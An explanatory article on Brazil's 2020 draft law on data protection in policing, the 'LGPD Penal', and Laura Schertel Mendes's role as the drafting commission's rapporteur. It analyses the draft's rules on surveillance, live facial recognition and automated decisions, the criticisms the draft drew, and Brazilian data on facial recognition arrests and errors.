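# Laura Schertel Mendes and Brazil's 2020 draft law on data protection in policing and criminal prosecution

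## Why the draft was written, and Schertel Mendes's part in it

The "LGPD Penal" is a draft Brazilian law on how police, prosecutors and other authorities may use personal data when they keep public order or investigate and punish crime. A commission of fifteen jurists wrote it for the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's Congress, and delivered it on 5 November 2020. Its nickname comes from Brazil's general data protection law, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD, Law 13.709 of 2018), which does not cover policing or criminal investigation. Most of the draft's 68 articles, arranged in 12 chapters, deal with standard data protection matters such as who may hold a file and for how long. A few set conditions for technology that identifies people in real time and for automated decisions about them. Brazilian legislators returned to both subjects when they began work on an AI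 law.

Laura Schertel Mendes was the commission's rapporteur. *Direitos Fundamentais e Processo Penal na Era Digital* (Brito Cruz and Simão, 2022), which prints her 2021 talk on the draft, describes her as a professor of civil law at the University of Brasília (UnB) and at the IDP, a law school in the same city. She took her doctorate in private law at the Humboldt University in Berlin with a thesis on data protection, published in Germany in 2015. By her own account, she began working on what became the LGPD in 2009 or 2010. The Senado Federal, the upper house of Congress, invited her to speak on one of the earlier data protection bills, number 330 of 2013, and later invited her to a hearing on the LGPD's first five years. She now co-directs CEDIS, the IDP's research centre, and is a scientific coordinator of its study of the LGPD in the courts, *Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais* (CEDIS-IDP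 and Jusbrasil, 2026).

### What the LGPD leaves out

Article 4, III of the LGPD excludes data processing done exclusively for public security, national defence, state security, or the investigation and repression of criminal offences. Paragraph 1 of the same article calls for a specific law to govern such processing. That law must contain measures that are proportionate and strictly necessary to the public interest, and it must respect due process, the LGPD's general principles and the rights of data subjects, the people whom the data describe. The commission (Comissão de Juristas) read this as a command to legislate, as it explained in the *Exposição de Motivos*, the statement that accompanies the draft.

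According to the statement, the missing law causes two problems. First, Brazil does not meet international standards for handling data, so its police and prosecutors cannot fully join networks such as Interpol or use their databases. The commission also expected that Brazilian authorities could exchange more data with Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, if the EU issued an "adequacy decision", a formal finding that another country protects data about as well as the EU does. Second, without a statute, new investigative techniques are open to challenge in Brazilian courts. The statement cites no refused request or collapsed case, so it is hard to tell how much these problems were hindering Brazilian investigators.

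The other problem affected citizens. No general rule set out when the police could process someone's data, how open they had to be about it or how securely they had to keep the results. There were also no general requirements for new surveillance technology, which the commission said allowed a degree of monitoring unthinkable a few years earlier. It described the outcome as a very large asymmetry of power between the state and the individual.

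The pairing was politically useful because it gave the police their own reason to want the law. It also meant the draft had two tasks, and much of the later dispute is about whether the commission adequately handled the one meant to serve investigators.

### Secrecy and the flow of data

Schertel Mendes gave her own version of the argument in 2021, at an online congress held from 30 August to 3 September by InternetLab, a research centre on law and technology in São Paulo. She said that Brazilian criminal law protects secrecy by setting out which communications and records are confidential and when the authorities may break that confidentiality. Her main example was the statute on telephone interception. She credited the formulation to Jacqueline Abreu, another member of the commission. Brazil lacked, she said, a general rule on how personal data move through policing and criminal justice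 when secrecy does not protect them.

She used an example from the press. Reporters had found that police were arresting people on the basis of photographs held at police stations, and nobody knew how the photographs had got there. Many of those arrested had no criminal record. A photograph of a face is hardly a secret, so a law focused on breaches of secrecy does little to regulate how police obtain it or how long they may keep it. She didn't say how many such arrests there were, so the example shows the kind of harm she had in mind more than its extent.

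She then made the broader point that data that look trivial one by one can reveal a great deal when combined, an idea she traced to the data protection debates of the 1970s in Europe and the United States. In commerce the result is economic loss or intrusive monitoring, but in a criminal case a person may lose their liberty.

Heloisa Estellita, a professor of criminal law who also sat on the commission, discusses a second case in the same volume. In December 2019 the Supreme Court held that COAF, Brazil's financial intelligence unit, may pass its reports to prosecutors without a judge's prior permission. The dispute was about confidential financial information. But Estellita points out that COAF also handles a lot of data that no secrecy rule covers, such as records of dealings in jewellery and real estate, and that the Court mostly did not reason in terms of data protection. She attributes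 this partly to timing, since the LGPD was not yet in force and the Court's leading decision on personal data came only in May 2020.

Brazilian law already had some rules on data outside the classic secrets. ENCCLA's *Nota Técnica* (2021), a critical assessment of the draft from a network of Brazilian public bodies that work against corruption and money laundering, lists several statutes. The law on criminal identification governs records of personal data, including genetic profiles. The money laundering law gives investigators access to subscriber details, and the Code of Criminal Procedure gives them access to subscriber details and metadata in human trafficking cases. Each of these provisions covers one kind of record or one group of crimes, and deals mostly with how the authorities obtain the data. The list is therefore consistent with Schertel Mendes's complaint that no general regulation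 existed.

Schertel Mendes thought the fundamental constitutional right to data protection, which the Supreme Court had recognised, also covered criminal matters. But such a right still needs a statute to set out what a police force must record and whom a citizen can ask about it.

### The commission and her office in it

Rodrigo Maia, then president of the Chamber, created the 2020 commission by an act of 26 November 2019. The plan came from an agreement between the Chamber and the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional federal law. Orlando Silva, a deputy who had been rapporteur of the bill that became the LGPD, led the negotiations. These details come from a December 2019 news bulletin, Fonte Segura's *Bolsonaro assina acordo de cooperação internacional para policiamento em áreas de fronteira*, which also lists the members.

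Nefi Cordeiro and Antonio Saldanha Palheiro, both judges of the STJ, were president and vice-president, and the criminal lawyer Pedro Ivo Velloso was secretary. The other members were Schertel Mendes, Estellita and Abreu; Danilo Doneda, whom the Chamber had put forward for the national data protection council; the jurists Ingo Sarlet, Tércio Sampaio Ferraz Júnior, Jorge Octávio Lavocat Galvão, Davi Tangerino, Humberto Barrionuevo Fabretti and Juliana Abrusio; Eduardo Queiroz, from the federal public defender's office; and Vladimir Aras, from the federal prosecution service. Schertel Mendes later recalled that there were also members from the state prosecution services. The bulletin does not list a police post for any of the fifteen.

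The commission's mandate covered only public security and criminal investigation, although Fonte Segura reported that the new law would extend to national defence. The two acts by which Maia later extended the commission's deadline, Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato do Presidente* (2020), cite only letters (a) and (d) of the LGPD's exclusion, which refer to those two purposes. Article 4 of the draft accordingly excludes data that an authority processes exclusively for national defence or state security. Even if Congress had passed the whole draft, these two of the LGPD's four excluded purposes would still have had no law of their own.

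The extensions, dated 23 March and 27 July 2020, added 120 days each. Between those dates, the commission held a public seminar on the mornings of 6, 8 and 10 July. The programme, Câmara dos Deputados' *Seminário Internacional da Comissão de Juristas* (2020), lists speakers from the European Commission, Eurojust, Brazil's federal prosecution service and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, as well as judges and academics from Brazil and Germany. One panel covered smart devices, facial recognition and DNA databases, and another covered the reform of the Code of Criminal Procedure, then before Congress. Neither the programme nor the commission's membership includes anyone from a police force.

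Outside groups also wrote to the commission, including the research association Data Privacy Brasil, which sent a technical note on what such a law should contain. The association later published the note with a commissioned legal opinion as *Proteção de dados no campo penal e de segurança pública* (2021). By October 2020 a working version of the law, the *Anteprojeto de Lei de Proteção de Dados para segurança pública* (2020), was circulating under the heading "minuta", or draft. Its opening article was already nearly final.

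Cordeiro handed the finished text to Maia on 5 November, a little over eleven months after the commission began and only seven weeks after the LGPD came into force. Schertel Mendes said in a 2021 talk that the work took about a year and a half, but the Chamber's dates show a shorter period. As Crusoé's *Comissão entrega a Maia projeto sobre proteção de dados de investigações* explained on the day of the delivery, handing over the text did not start a legislative procedure. The text was an *anteprojeto*, a draft that becomes a bill only when a member of Congress introduces it. At the time of her talk, Schertel Mendes still hoped that one would.

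Schertel Mendes was the commission's rapporteur ("relatora da Comissão"), according to the seminar programme on the Chamber's website. Fonte Segura had given her the same title in December 2019, and she used it of herself in 2021. In Brazilian legislative practice the rapporteur prepares the text that the others deliberate on, but this does not make her the author of particular clauses. The explanatory statement is written on behalf of the commission as a whole and attributes no article to any one member. She spoke of what "we" had decided, said that agreement had been hard to reach in so mixed a group, and credited colleagues with several of the arguments, including the prosecutors' reasons for preferring the National Council of Justice (CNJ) as supervisor. She also described the text as a proposal for others to criticise and said nothing in it was final. She can fairly be credited with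 the public case for the law, above all the argument about secrecy and flow, and with a central part in assembling a text that fifteen people negotiated.

### How the draft is built

The draft applies to any processing of personal data by a "competent authority" in public security or criminal prosecution, at federal, state and municipal level, and it counts police and financial intelligence as part of both. Article 9 allows such processing only when an authority needs the data for a task assigned to it by law, when it is carrying out a public policy laid down in law, or when someone's life or physical safety is in concrete and imminent danger. Consent is not a ground for processing, although the draft defines the term. The conditions are stricter where the risk is higher. Sensitive data, such as those on race, religion, political opinion, health, genetics or biometrics, require a statute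 that provides for their use, and the authority must write an impact report and inform the CNJ. Secret data also require a statute, and authorities may use them only for criminal prosecution, not for general policing. If a private company holds the secret data, investigators need a prior court order that targets specific suspects and rests on evidence of their involvement, though the existing duty to report suspicious transactions remains. Monitoring technology and other high-risk processing form a further tier, covered in a separate chapter.

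Schertel Mendes was most concerned about data that are neither sensitive nor secret. For these, the draft relies on record-keeping and limits on sharing. Its definition of a database includes paper records, so it would cover an album of photographs at a police station. The police would have to record where each category of data came from, their legal basis for holding it and how long they intend to keep it. As far as possible, they would also have to separate data about suspects and convicts from data about victims, witnesses and other people. A person could ask where their data came from and demand that the police correct or erase data they should not have, but article 20 lets an authority delay or refuse access if an answer would harm an investigation. This exception is broad enough to affect the cases she described.

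Authorities may share data only if they have a basis in law, a court's permission or a lawful joint operation. Article 45 bars police from giving prosecuting bodies direct and continuous access to databases built for public security, unless another law allows it, the data are already public or a specific investigation or case calls for them. Each request must include reasons, and the authorities must keep a log of who viewed which data for at least five years. The draft would also add to the Penal Code the crime of transmitting personal data without legal authority, for improper gain or to harm someone, with a sentence of one to four years in prison.

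The commission borrowed most of this, as it acknowledged in its statement. The principles and the rights of data subjects follow the LGPD, as the LGPD itself required. The rules on records of processing, security and transfers abroad draw on EU Directive 2016/680, which regulates police and criminal justice data separately from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The rules on transfers also draw on Portuguese legislation. For surveillance technology, the commission instead cited recent American legislation, chiefly that of New York City and Washington State, and took from it the idea that the authorities should have to describe a technology and its likely effects before they may use it.

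## What the draft says about surveillance, facial recognition and automated decisions

Article 42 of the 2020 draft adopts the American idea that authorities should describe a technology before they use it. The draft defines monitoring technology as any device, program or computer system that can process personal data captured or analysed in video, image, audio or similar form. This broad definition includes ordinary security cameras and the software that searches their recordings.

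Article 42 does not make clear whether all monitoring technology needs its own law. It requires a specific law for monitoring technologies or data processing "that represent high risk", and in the Portuguese those words could describe both or only the processing. The Comissão de Juristas wrote in its explanatory statement that monitoring technology always needs a specific law, but then described criteria for identifying its high-risk uses. If all monitoring technology needed one, a town could not put a police camera over a car park without legislation, so it is more practical to read the requirement as covering only high-risk uses.

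### Article 42: legislation before deployment

Anyone assessing the risk must consider at least seven factors:

- the nature of the data
- the specific purposes of the processing
- the number of bodies that handle the data
- the number of people it may affect
- whether it involves a new technology
- the possibility of discriminatory treatment
- what the people concerned could legitimately expect

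The draft does not specify who makes the assessment or how to weigh the factors. For police facial recognition, the result is almost certain because the software uses biometric data and can affect everyone who walks past a camera.

Where the risk is high, the authority needs a specific law, and legislators must have a regulatory impact analysis when they debate it. The analysis must describe what the technology can do, any tests of its effects on health and safety, any unequal effects on particular populations, and the planned countermeasures. It must also be open to public consultation. The draft does not specify who must write the analysis, or any consequence if a legislature passes the law without one.

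The law must contain a use policy that covers data access, retention and sharing, security measures such as encryption, staff training, internal audits, and when the authority must update its impact report. The authority writes that report once the law is in force, under the same headings as the analysis and the use policy. *Comentários ao Anteprojeto de Lei de Proteção de Dados* (Lemos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021), a commentary from the Rio de Janeiro research institute ITS, describes three levels of protection: the law with its prior analysis, the guarantees inside the law, and the later report.

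These rules would have applied to systems already in use. A survey by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, found 48 publicly reported facial recognition projects in the country since 2011, 13 of them in public security (cited in Santos 2021, *Reconhecimento facial*). Articles 67 and 68 would have given authorities a year from the law's publication to make their data processing comply, after which any processing that did not comply would have been unlawful. The CNJ could have set rules for adapting existing databases gradually.

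The draft defines "monitoring technology" but often uses "surveillance technology", which it does not define. The undefined term seems to be left over from the October 2020 working text, *Anteprojeto de Lei de Proteção de Dados para segurança pública*, which defined it and used it throughout. The commission then changed the term in the definition and in parts of the chapter, but not in article 43. A court would probably treat the two terms as equivalent.

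A more serious problem is that Article 42 requires a "surveillance impact report" before the specific law, but the draft never defines it. In October there was a single "data protection and surveillance impact report", with a list of contents. In November the commission split this into a regulatory impact analysis for legislators and a data protection impact report for the authority. It defined both, but kept a version of the old name in the article's opening sentence. Lemos and colleagues take the surveillance report to be the regulatory impact analysis, while Santos treats it as a separate document built on the risk factors. The difference matters because the duty to consult the public applies only to the regulatory impact analysis.

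### Article 43: live identification

Article 43 bars police and other authorities, in public security work, from using surveillance technology combined directly with techniques that identify unspecified people continuously and in real time, unless the use is connected to an individualised criminal prosecution and authorised by law and a court decision. The article does not name facial recognition, and its wording would also cover systems that recognise people by voice or gait.

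The ban applies only to public security activity, which in the draft means preserving public order and preventing and detecting crime. It does not cover live identification that police carry out as part of a criminal prosecution, for instance to follow a suspect in an open investigation. The line between the two activities is unclear because the draft counts police intelligence as part of both, and the same police force may carry out both.

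The people identified must also be "indeterminate". This excludes verification, where a system compares one face with one stored image, such as a traveller's face with a passport photograph. Searching a crowd for named fugitives is harder to classify, because the police know whom they want but the cameras have to scan everybody. Lemos and colleagues think that such a search identifies indeterminate people. This seems the better reading, because the article would otherwise not cover most of the people scanned.

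The contents of the comparison database matter too. *Os grandes irmãos* (Almeida, 2022) reports that during the 2019 carnival, the authorities in Rio de Janeiro compared faces from 28 cameras in Copacabana with the databases of the civil police and the state's traffic department. The traffic department holds photographs of every licensed driver in the state, so the system could have recognised people nobody was looking for, whereas a watchlist of fugitives contains only people with a warrant against them.

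The conditions "in real time" and "continuously" must both be met, but the draft does not define "continuously", as critics quickly noticed. The exception is also vague, because a "connection" with a prosecution could be close or remote. As the article is worded, the law and the court decision authorise the prosecution activity, and the article does not clearly require a judge to approve the scanning itself.

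Article 43 covers identification in real time, so it does not apply if officers record a crowd and run the video through facial recognition software the next morning. They would still need a statute and an impact report under article 13, because biometric data count as sensitive. Article 42 would also apply, since the software is monitoring technology and the risks are much the same as in real-time use. Neither article 13 nor article 42 requires a court decision.

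That is a large difference for what may be a delay of a few hours. Lemos and colleagues mention a case in Washington, D.C., where police used facial recognition on an image from a Twitter video to identify a protester they suspected of assaulting an officer. A search like this can be limited to one face and one alleged crime, but article 43 would not prevent police from running every face in the same video.

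### Articles 23 to 26: automated decisions

An alert from a camera system may also lead to an automated decision, which the draft regulates separately in Article 23. The article covers decisions based on automated processing that affect a person's interests. Before making them, an authority must publish an impact report on its website and obtain authorisation from the CNJ, which examines the report and can refuse. The authority must notify the person that it uses automated decisions, and the person can ask for a human to review the result.

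Article 24 requires a specific law, as well as the CNJ's authorisation, for decisions that carry a high risk to fundamental rights or could lead to coercive measures or restrictions of rights. Legislators again need a regulatory impact analysis. These rules would apply to software that helped decide whom to arrest. The draft does not define "decision", but both articles refer to decisions "based on" automated processing, so they can also cover decisions in which a human takes part.

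Article 25 bars any coercive or rights-restricting measure based exclusively on an automated decision. An officer would need some ground for an arrest besides the computer's output, but the draft does not say what the officer must check or whether glancing at two photographs is enough. The person can ask for a review afterwards, but may already have spent a night in a cell by then.

Systems must be auditable and non-discriminatory, and their accuracy must be provable. Under article 26, audits must consider whether others can reproduce the results and how precise the system is, including its rate of false positives (matches with the wrong person) or false negatives (failures to recognise someone who is on the list). Trade secrets cannot restrict these audits, so the CNJ could inspect a supplier's algorithm. However, article 22 protects trade secrets when someone asks an authority about the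 criteria behind its processing, which can limit what individuals learn and would prevent a person the algorithm misidentified from inspecting it.

The test for discrimination in article 26 is based on how much weight a system gives to personal data, including socioeconomic circumstances and demographic data linked to where people live. This suits software that predicts offending, where a postcode can stand in for race, better than it suits facial recognition, where the main worry is that the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The audit criteria do not include error rates by group, although the article 42 analysis should cover unequal effects.

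Decisions under articles 23 and 24 may not be based on sensitive data, except biometric data. The exception allows for facial recognition and fingerprint matching. The draft lists genetic data separately from biometric data, so read literally, it would bar an authority from basing such a decision on an automated DNA match. The commission's explanatory statement does not discuss the exception.

### Supervision by the CNJ

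Article 44 gives the CNJ a weaker role over monitoring technology than it has over automated decisions. The CNJ issues opinions and recommendations and publishes an annual report on how authorities across Brazil use the technology. If someone complains of unlawful use, it must audit the legal basis, the safeguards and whether the impact report was published. The article does not let it approve a camera system in advance.

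After a breach, Article 63 lets the CNJ block or delete data and suspend processing for up to six months, renewable once, but does not provide for fines. Whether the CNJ could stop a facial recognition system before its first use depends on whether the system's alerts count as automated decisions.

### What changed between October and November

The working text had much the same structure, but the commission changed several rules in the final weeks.

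| Subject | October working text | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public security | Link to an individualised prosecution authorised by law | The same, plus a court decision |
| Assessment of high risk | No list of factors | Seven factors |
| Automated decisions that need a law | All those with adverse legal effects or a significant impact | Those with high risk to fundamental rights or possible coercive or restrictive measures |
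| Supervisor's prior authorisation of automated decisions | None | Required whenever they affect a person's interests |
| Personal profiles and predictions of offending | Named expressly | Not named |
| Sensitive data in automated decisions | Barred | Barred, except biometric data |
| Supervisor | ANPD | CNJ |

According to *Análise comparativa entre o anteprojeto de LGPD Penal e o PL 1515/2022* (Azevedo, Lima and colleagues, 2022), the commission changed the supervisor because it thought the ANPD lacked the necessary autonomy. The other changes had mixed effects on the text's strength. Live identification became harder to justify, and automated decisions required an outside check before use. But some of those decisions no longer needed a law, and predictions of reoffending were no longer expressly mentioned, although most would presumably still fall under article 24 because of their possible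 consequences.

The biometric exception was the most important change for facial recognition. Under the October text, police probably could not have stopped anyone based on a face match, because the decision would have relied on sensitive data. The November text allows such stops under certain conditions.

### A hypothetical street festival

Suppose police scan 100,000 faces at a street festival where 20 wanted people are present. The software turns each face into a mathematical template and compares it with the templates on a watchlist. As Almeida explains, the result is a degree of similarity rather than a yes or no, so someone has to decide how close a match must be to raise an alert. Assume that at the chosen threshold the system detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

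It then finds 18 of the 20 wanted people and wrongly flags about 100 of the other 99,980. Only about 15% of the roughly 118 alerts are right, despite a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, because innocent people outnumber wanted people by about 5,000 to one. For even half the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.018%.

Results from Bahia, a state in north-east Brazil, suggest that the example is plausible. At a 2019 festival in Feira de Santana, the cameras captured more than 1.3 million faces and produced 903 alerts, and police served 18 warrants and arrested 15 people, Brasil de Fato reported. Bahia's public security secretariat, SSP-BA (2019), told the Chamber of Deputies that there were 152 alerts at carnival, and that police stopped and took in 32 people and arrested one of them. An alert without an arrest isn't necessarily a mistake, because a wanted person can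 disappear into a crowd before officers arrive, but that doesn't easily explain the 31 people whom police took in and did not arrest.

Under Articles 13 and 42, the hypothetical plan needs a law that provides for the use of biometric data and contains a use policy. Police could not rely on their general duty to keep order instead. Without such a law, the plan would not satisfy these articles, even if the police had warrants.

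If the police treat the operation as public security, they need the exception in Article 43, and they would cite their warrants. A judge issued each one against a named person. The draft defines criminal prosecution activity to include the execution of sentences, so a warrant to return a convict to prison counts as well as one against a suspect. The existing warrants arguably suffice, because the article requires a court to authorise the prosecution activity and doesn't mention the scan.

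The argument against this is that no judge had the other 99,980 people in mind. If old warrants are enough, police could scan crowds at any time for everyone on a national list, and the ban would do little. Santos reads article 43 as ruling out generic, round-the-clock use and requiring a judge to authorise the surveillance itself. Lemos and colleagues accept that police could look for one person with a warrant, but doubt whether a simultaneous search for hundreds is still "individualised". The wording supports the police, although Santos's reading fits the purpose of the ban better. The requirement of a court decision, which the commission added late, excludes investigations in which no judge has been involved. It does not settle the matter because it does not specify what the judge must have decided.

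The police might also avoid the question by classifying the whole operation as criminal prosecution, arguing that its only aim is to execute warrants. Article 43 would then not apply, but they would still need the specific law.

Bahia's December 2024 rules on facial recognition alerts (Governo da Bahia, 2024) refer to the BNMP, a national database of warrants and prisoners developed within the CNJ. If police drew their watchlist from the BNMP, the CNJ would be in the awkward position of supervising a use of its own data.

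**Articles 23 to 26.** An alert that leads to an arrest falls under article 24, so the police need both a law and the CNJ's authorisation. They may not detain any of the 118 people solely because of the alert. An officer who compares the photographs and checks documents should catch most of the 100 or so errors, but many of the people wrongly flagged will already have had to prove who they are. It is unclear whether a brief stop restricts their rights. If it does, someone must check each alert before officers approach anybody.

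An audit could report a false positive rate of 0.1% without revealing that 85% of the alerts were wrong. Article 26 does refer to *precisão*, which in statistics means the share of alerts that are right, but the word also means exactness in everyday Portuguese, and the draft does not define it.

Article 15 requires the police to immediately discard data that are irrelevant or excessive for their purpose. That should include the roughly 99,880 faces that raise no alert, unless the police can argue that the footage might help to solve a crime reported later. Almeida compares two British forces that deleted the data of people who did not match anyone on the list. South Wales Police also deleted its matches at the end of each deployment, while London's Metropolitan Police kept them, including false positives, for 30 days. Article 15 seems closer to the Welsh practice. But prompt deletion would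 leave the CNJ's auditors with less evidence of whom the system had wrongly flagged.

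## What critics objected to, and what the disagreements turn on

Investigators feared that the draft would keep them from doing their work. Digital rights researchers welcomed it but doubted that its limits on facial recognition would hold. Critics in both groups also questioned the choice of the National Council of Justice (CNJ) as supervisor.

### The investigators' case

In its 2021 technical note, the anti-corruption network ENCCLA argued that the Constitution protects security as well as privacy. Article 1 of the draft lists only liberty, privacy and the free development of personality as protected rights. ENCCLA wanted to add security, and to make data sharing between authorities a second aim of the law. This could have mattered in practice, because judges often interpret unclear provisions in light of a law's stated aims, and the draft has several such provisions.

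ENCCLA's main concern was data sharing. It said that articles 45 to 52 would make cooperation between police, prosecutors and other agencies completely unworkable. It preferred Portugal's law, one of the commission's own models, which provides that its data protection rules do not restrict exchanges between police and judicial authorities. The commission's answer is that it wanted data to be shared, but under rules. The act that created the commission, quoted in Brito Cruz and Simão, cites the need for a law securing the circulation of data between authorities as a reason for the project. Article 45 also allows requests for data in specific investigations.

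ENCCLA's main example was COAF, the financial intelligence unit. ENCCLA warned that the draft would stop COAF from sharing data continuously and directly, despite the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling in COAF's favour and the international standards on money laundering. But the ruling is narrower than ENCCLA suggests, since according to Estellita's chapter in Brito Cruz and Simão, it allows COAF to send its reports only through formal communications, with guaranteed secrecy and a certified recipient. The draft makes an exception for sharing that another law allows, and the money laundering law already authorises those reports, so COAF could presumably keep sending them.

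ENCCLA wanted Congress to delete article 48, which treats data sharing by private companies as exceptional. It pointed out that prosecutors can already demand most such data under the Constitution and several statutes, without a judge's approval. It also feared that article 10, which bars companies from processing data for policing unless a public body is in charge, would apply to firms that investigate fraud against their own customers and then report it. That worry is reasonable, but ENCCLA observes that article 10 repeats a rule in the LGPD, which was already in force, and it named no investigation that the rule had blocked.

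Other objections were about workload. Under article 11, investigators who request data must explain why the request is suitable, necessary and proportionate in the particular case. Article 24 requires outside authorisation for some automated decisions, and ENCCLA said this would obstruct the use of software that investigators need to sort large volumes of bank, tax and telephone records. ENCCLA seems to have read the article too broadly, because sorting records is not normally a decision about a person, although a program that ranked suspects would be a harder case.

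ENCCLA's constitutional objection to article 42 is stronger than its complaint that the draft defines neither monitoring technology nor high risk. Article 5 defines the first, and article 42 lists factors for judging the second. The Constitution requires a complementary law, which needs a larger majority than an ordinary one, to set the rules for how legislatures make laws. If ENCCLA is right, an ordinary law like the draft could not require legislators to obtain an impact analysis, with its public consultation, before they approve a surveillance technology.

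ENCCLA considered it disproportionate for article 43 to require a law, an individualised prosecution and a court decision together, because police could then never use live identification to prevent crime. It wanted the draft law to set standards for an impact report instead. It also asked for 24 months to prepare rather than 12, so that agencies could budget for the changes, and asked Congress to drop the clause that made late compliance unlawful.

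Congress could grant several of these requests, especially the longer preparation time, without weakening the draft much. But ENCCLA ideally wanted to leave the existing rules on sharing and access unchanged. That would not address the problem in Schertel Mendes's example, where photographs turn up in police stations without explanation.

### Doubts about the draft's limits

Data Privacy Brasil had asked the commission for two separate assessments, one by the authority that uses the data and one for legislators before they authorise a new intrusion. The November draft has both, but article 42 requires the assessment for legislators only where the risk is high. The association wanted one for every such law. It reasoned that legislators judge a measure before anyone has chosen a particular system, so the level of risk should not decide whether they need an assessment. It also wanted the law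 to define "behavioural profile" as a key concept for automated decisions, which the final draft does not do. The association had worked with the commission since early 2020, but sent the note containing these requests only three days before the commission delivered its text.

The legal opinion published with the note goes further. Eduardo Viana, Lucas Montenegro and Orlandino Gleizer start from the German constitutional idea that the state must leave all personal data alone unless a law authorises it to intervene. They argue that the law must specify the kind of danger that justifies the measure, not merely mention public security.

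Estellita relies on the same theory in her chapter. She distinguishes between a rule that gives an agency a task and a rule that lets it intrude on someone's rights. Prosecutors have the task of investigating crime, for instance, but they need a separate rule before they can tap a telephone. By that standard, article 9 of the draft looks too broad, because it allows any processing an authority needs for a task the law assigns it. This general rule would probably cover ordinary photographs in a police album, the data that most worried Schertel Mendes.

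Lemos and colleagues called the draft a good starting point and supported its restrictions on live identification, but objected that article 43 leaves too much for others to decide. A 2020 law of the Federal District, for example, defines "continuous surveillance" as tracking an identified person's movements in public places for more than 72 hours. If courts used that definition, a weekend of scanning at a festival would not count as continuous, and article 43 would not apply. Other states could choose other definitions, so protection would depend on where a person was.

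### Whether a law and a court order are enough

Prosecutors did not all share ENCCLA's view of live identification. Carlos Bruno Ferreira, a federal prosecutor who contributed to Brito Cruz and Simão, recommended the approach of the EU's 2021 proposal for an AI regulation. Under that approach, police could use live biometric identification only when strictly necessary, for purposes such as finding victims, averting an imminent threat to life or pursuing serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority would normally have to approve its use beforehand, with limits on the place, the time and the people sought. Ferreira stressed that police should not use it in minor cases. He also wanted humans to check the results, and cited a robbery conviction in Lyon that stood because prosecutors had evidence besides the facial recognition match.

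This is close to what article 43 would require if the judge had to approve the scanning itself. Many Brazilian organisations reject even that. Brasil de Fato (2023) reported in December on a letter from 50 groups and on the campaign *Tire o meu rosto da sua mira* ("Take my face out of your sights"), which calls for a complete ban. Pablo Nunes, who coordinates the research centre CESeC, also asked for a general ban in a 2025 presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*. Failing that, he wanted a specific law with strong safeguards, which is roughly the model of article 42.

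Police went ahead with facial recognition without waiting for a law. Public security had about 200 facial recognition projects, according to the December 2023 report. In April 2025, CESeC and the federal public defender's office (DPU) counted 376 active projects able to monitor nearly 83 million people, or about 40% of the population, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). Slides on the same survey, CESeC/DPU's *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), give lower figures of 337 projects and 81 million people, while Nunes's presentation gives 442 projects and 87 million people. The totals are imprecise, but they show clear growth. The population figures are estimates of how many people the systems could watch, not counts of faces scanned.

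The police can point to arrests made with facial recognition. It has helped the military police of Minas Gerais find and arrest more than 2,500 people with open warrants since 2025, according to *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a prender mais de 2,5 mil pessoas com mandados* (Cândido, 2026). São Paulo's city government counts more than 3,500 arrests of fugitives since July 2024 through its camera programme, Smart Sampa. It also credits the programme's 50,000 cameras with helping the municipal guard arrest 6,000 people caught in the act (Prefeitura de São Paulo, *Smart Sampa auxilia GCM em 6 mil prisões em flagrante*, 2026). Those 6,000 arrests are little evidence of what facial recognition contributes, since officers can arrest someone they see committing a robbery without knowing who it is.

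Nobody has shown that the cameras reduce crime. Nunes described a study of Smart Sampa, which costs R$10 million a month, that found no significant effect on São Paulo's crime figures. The study used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a place that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. In Bahia, robberies of pedestrians and crimes against life did not change significantly between 2019 and 2022, according to a researcher quoted in Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades*. These findings don't rule out a small effect, and arresting fugitives can be worthwhile even if the crime rate stays the same.

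The best recent figures on wrongful detentions come from Smart Sampa's own data, which the news site Núcleo Jornalismo obtained and Miguel (2026) summarised in *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros*. Between November 2024 and November 2025, police mistakenly took 211 people to a police station and later released them. In 67% of these cases (about 141), the authorities had failed to cancel an old warrant. Another 28% (about 59) involved problems with the face match.

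If the city's 3,500 arrests were spread evenly over time, police made about 1,600 a year, so there was roughly one mistaken detention for every seven or eight fugitives arrested. This rough comparison leaves out anyone officers stopped in the street and let go. The system's false-alarm rate cannot be calculated without the number of alerts and of faces scanned.

Police arrested one of the 211, a man at a public health clinic, because a 2018 warrant was still active although he was already serving his sentence in an open regime. A judge noticed the mistake only the next day. The city celebrated the arrest on YouTube, where colleagues saw it while he was applying for a job as a driver. The São Paulo state court awarded him R$5,000. It treated the public exposure as serious but, in Miguel's account, played down the loss of liberty.

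In this case, the software recognised the right man and a court had issued the warrant. Article 43 would therefore not have protected him if an existing warrant counts as the court decision it requires. A more accurate algorithm would not have protected him either, but an officer who checked with the court before the arrest might have.

The evidence on race is older and thinner. CESeC found 184 arrests through facial recognition in 2019, and more than 90% of those arrested were Black, according to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. It found 509 arrests for 2019 to 2022, but Nunes said the true number was much higher. The 90% figure is well above the Black share of Brazil's population, even when people of mixed race are counted as Black, as Brazilian researchers usually do. But Bahia, which uses the technology most, has a much larger Black majority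 than the country as a whole, which could explain part of the gap.

The figure also describes arrests, not errors. Even perfectly accurate software would reproduce any racial bias in who ends up with a warrant. Evidence of unequal errors comes mainly from abroad. Lemos and colleagues cite a 2019 study by NIST, the American standards institute, in which most systems were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black or Asian faces than those of white men. Software has improved since, although Nunes says that studies from 2025 still find bias. São Paulo could help show whether errors are unequal in Brazil by publishing the race of the people its system flags, correctly and incorrectly. Miguel cites a 2025 master's thesis by Vinícius Lopacinski that calls for such data.

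In November 2026, São Paulo's police opened an inquiry into failures in Smart Sampa after confidential data had been exposed online for about 11 months, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para investigar falhas no Smart Sampa* (2026). A court order limiting what police may do with data does not prevent leaks.

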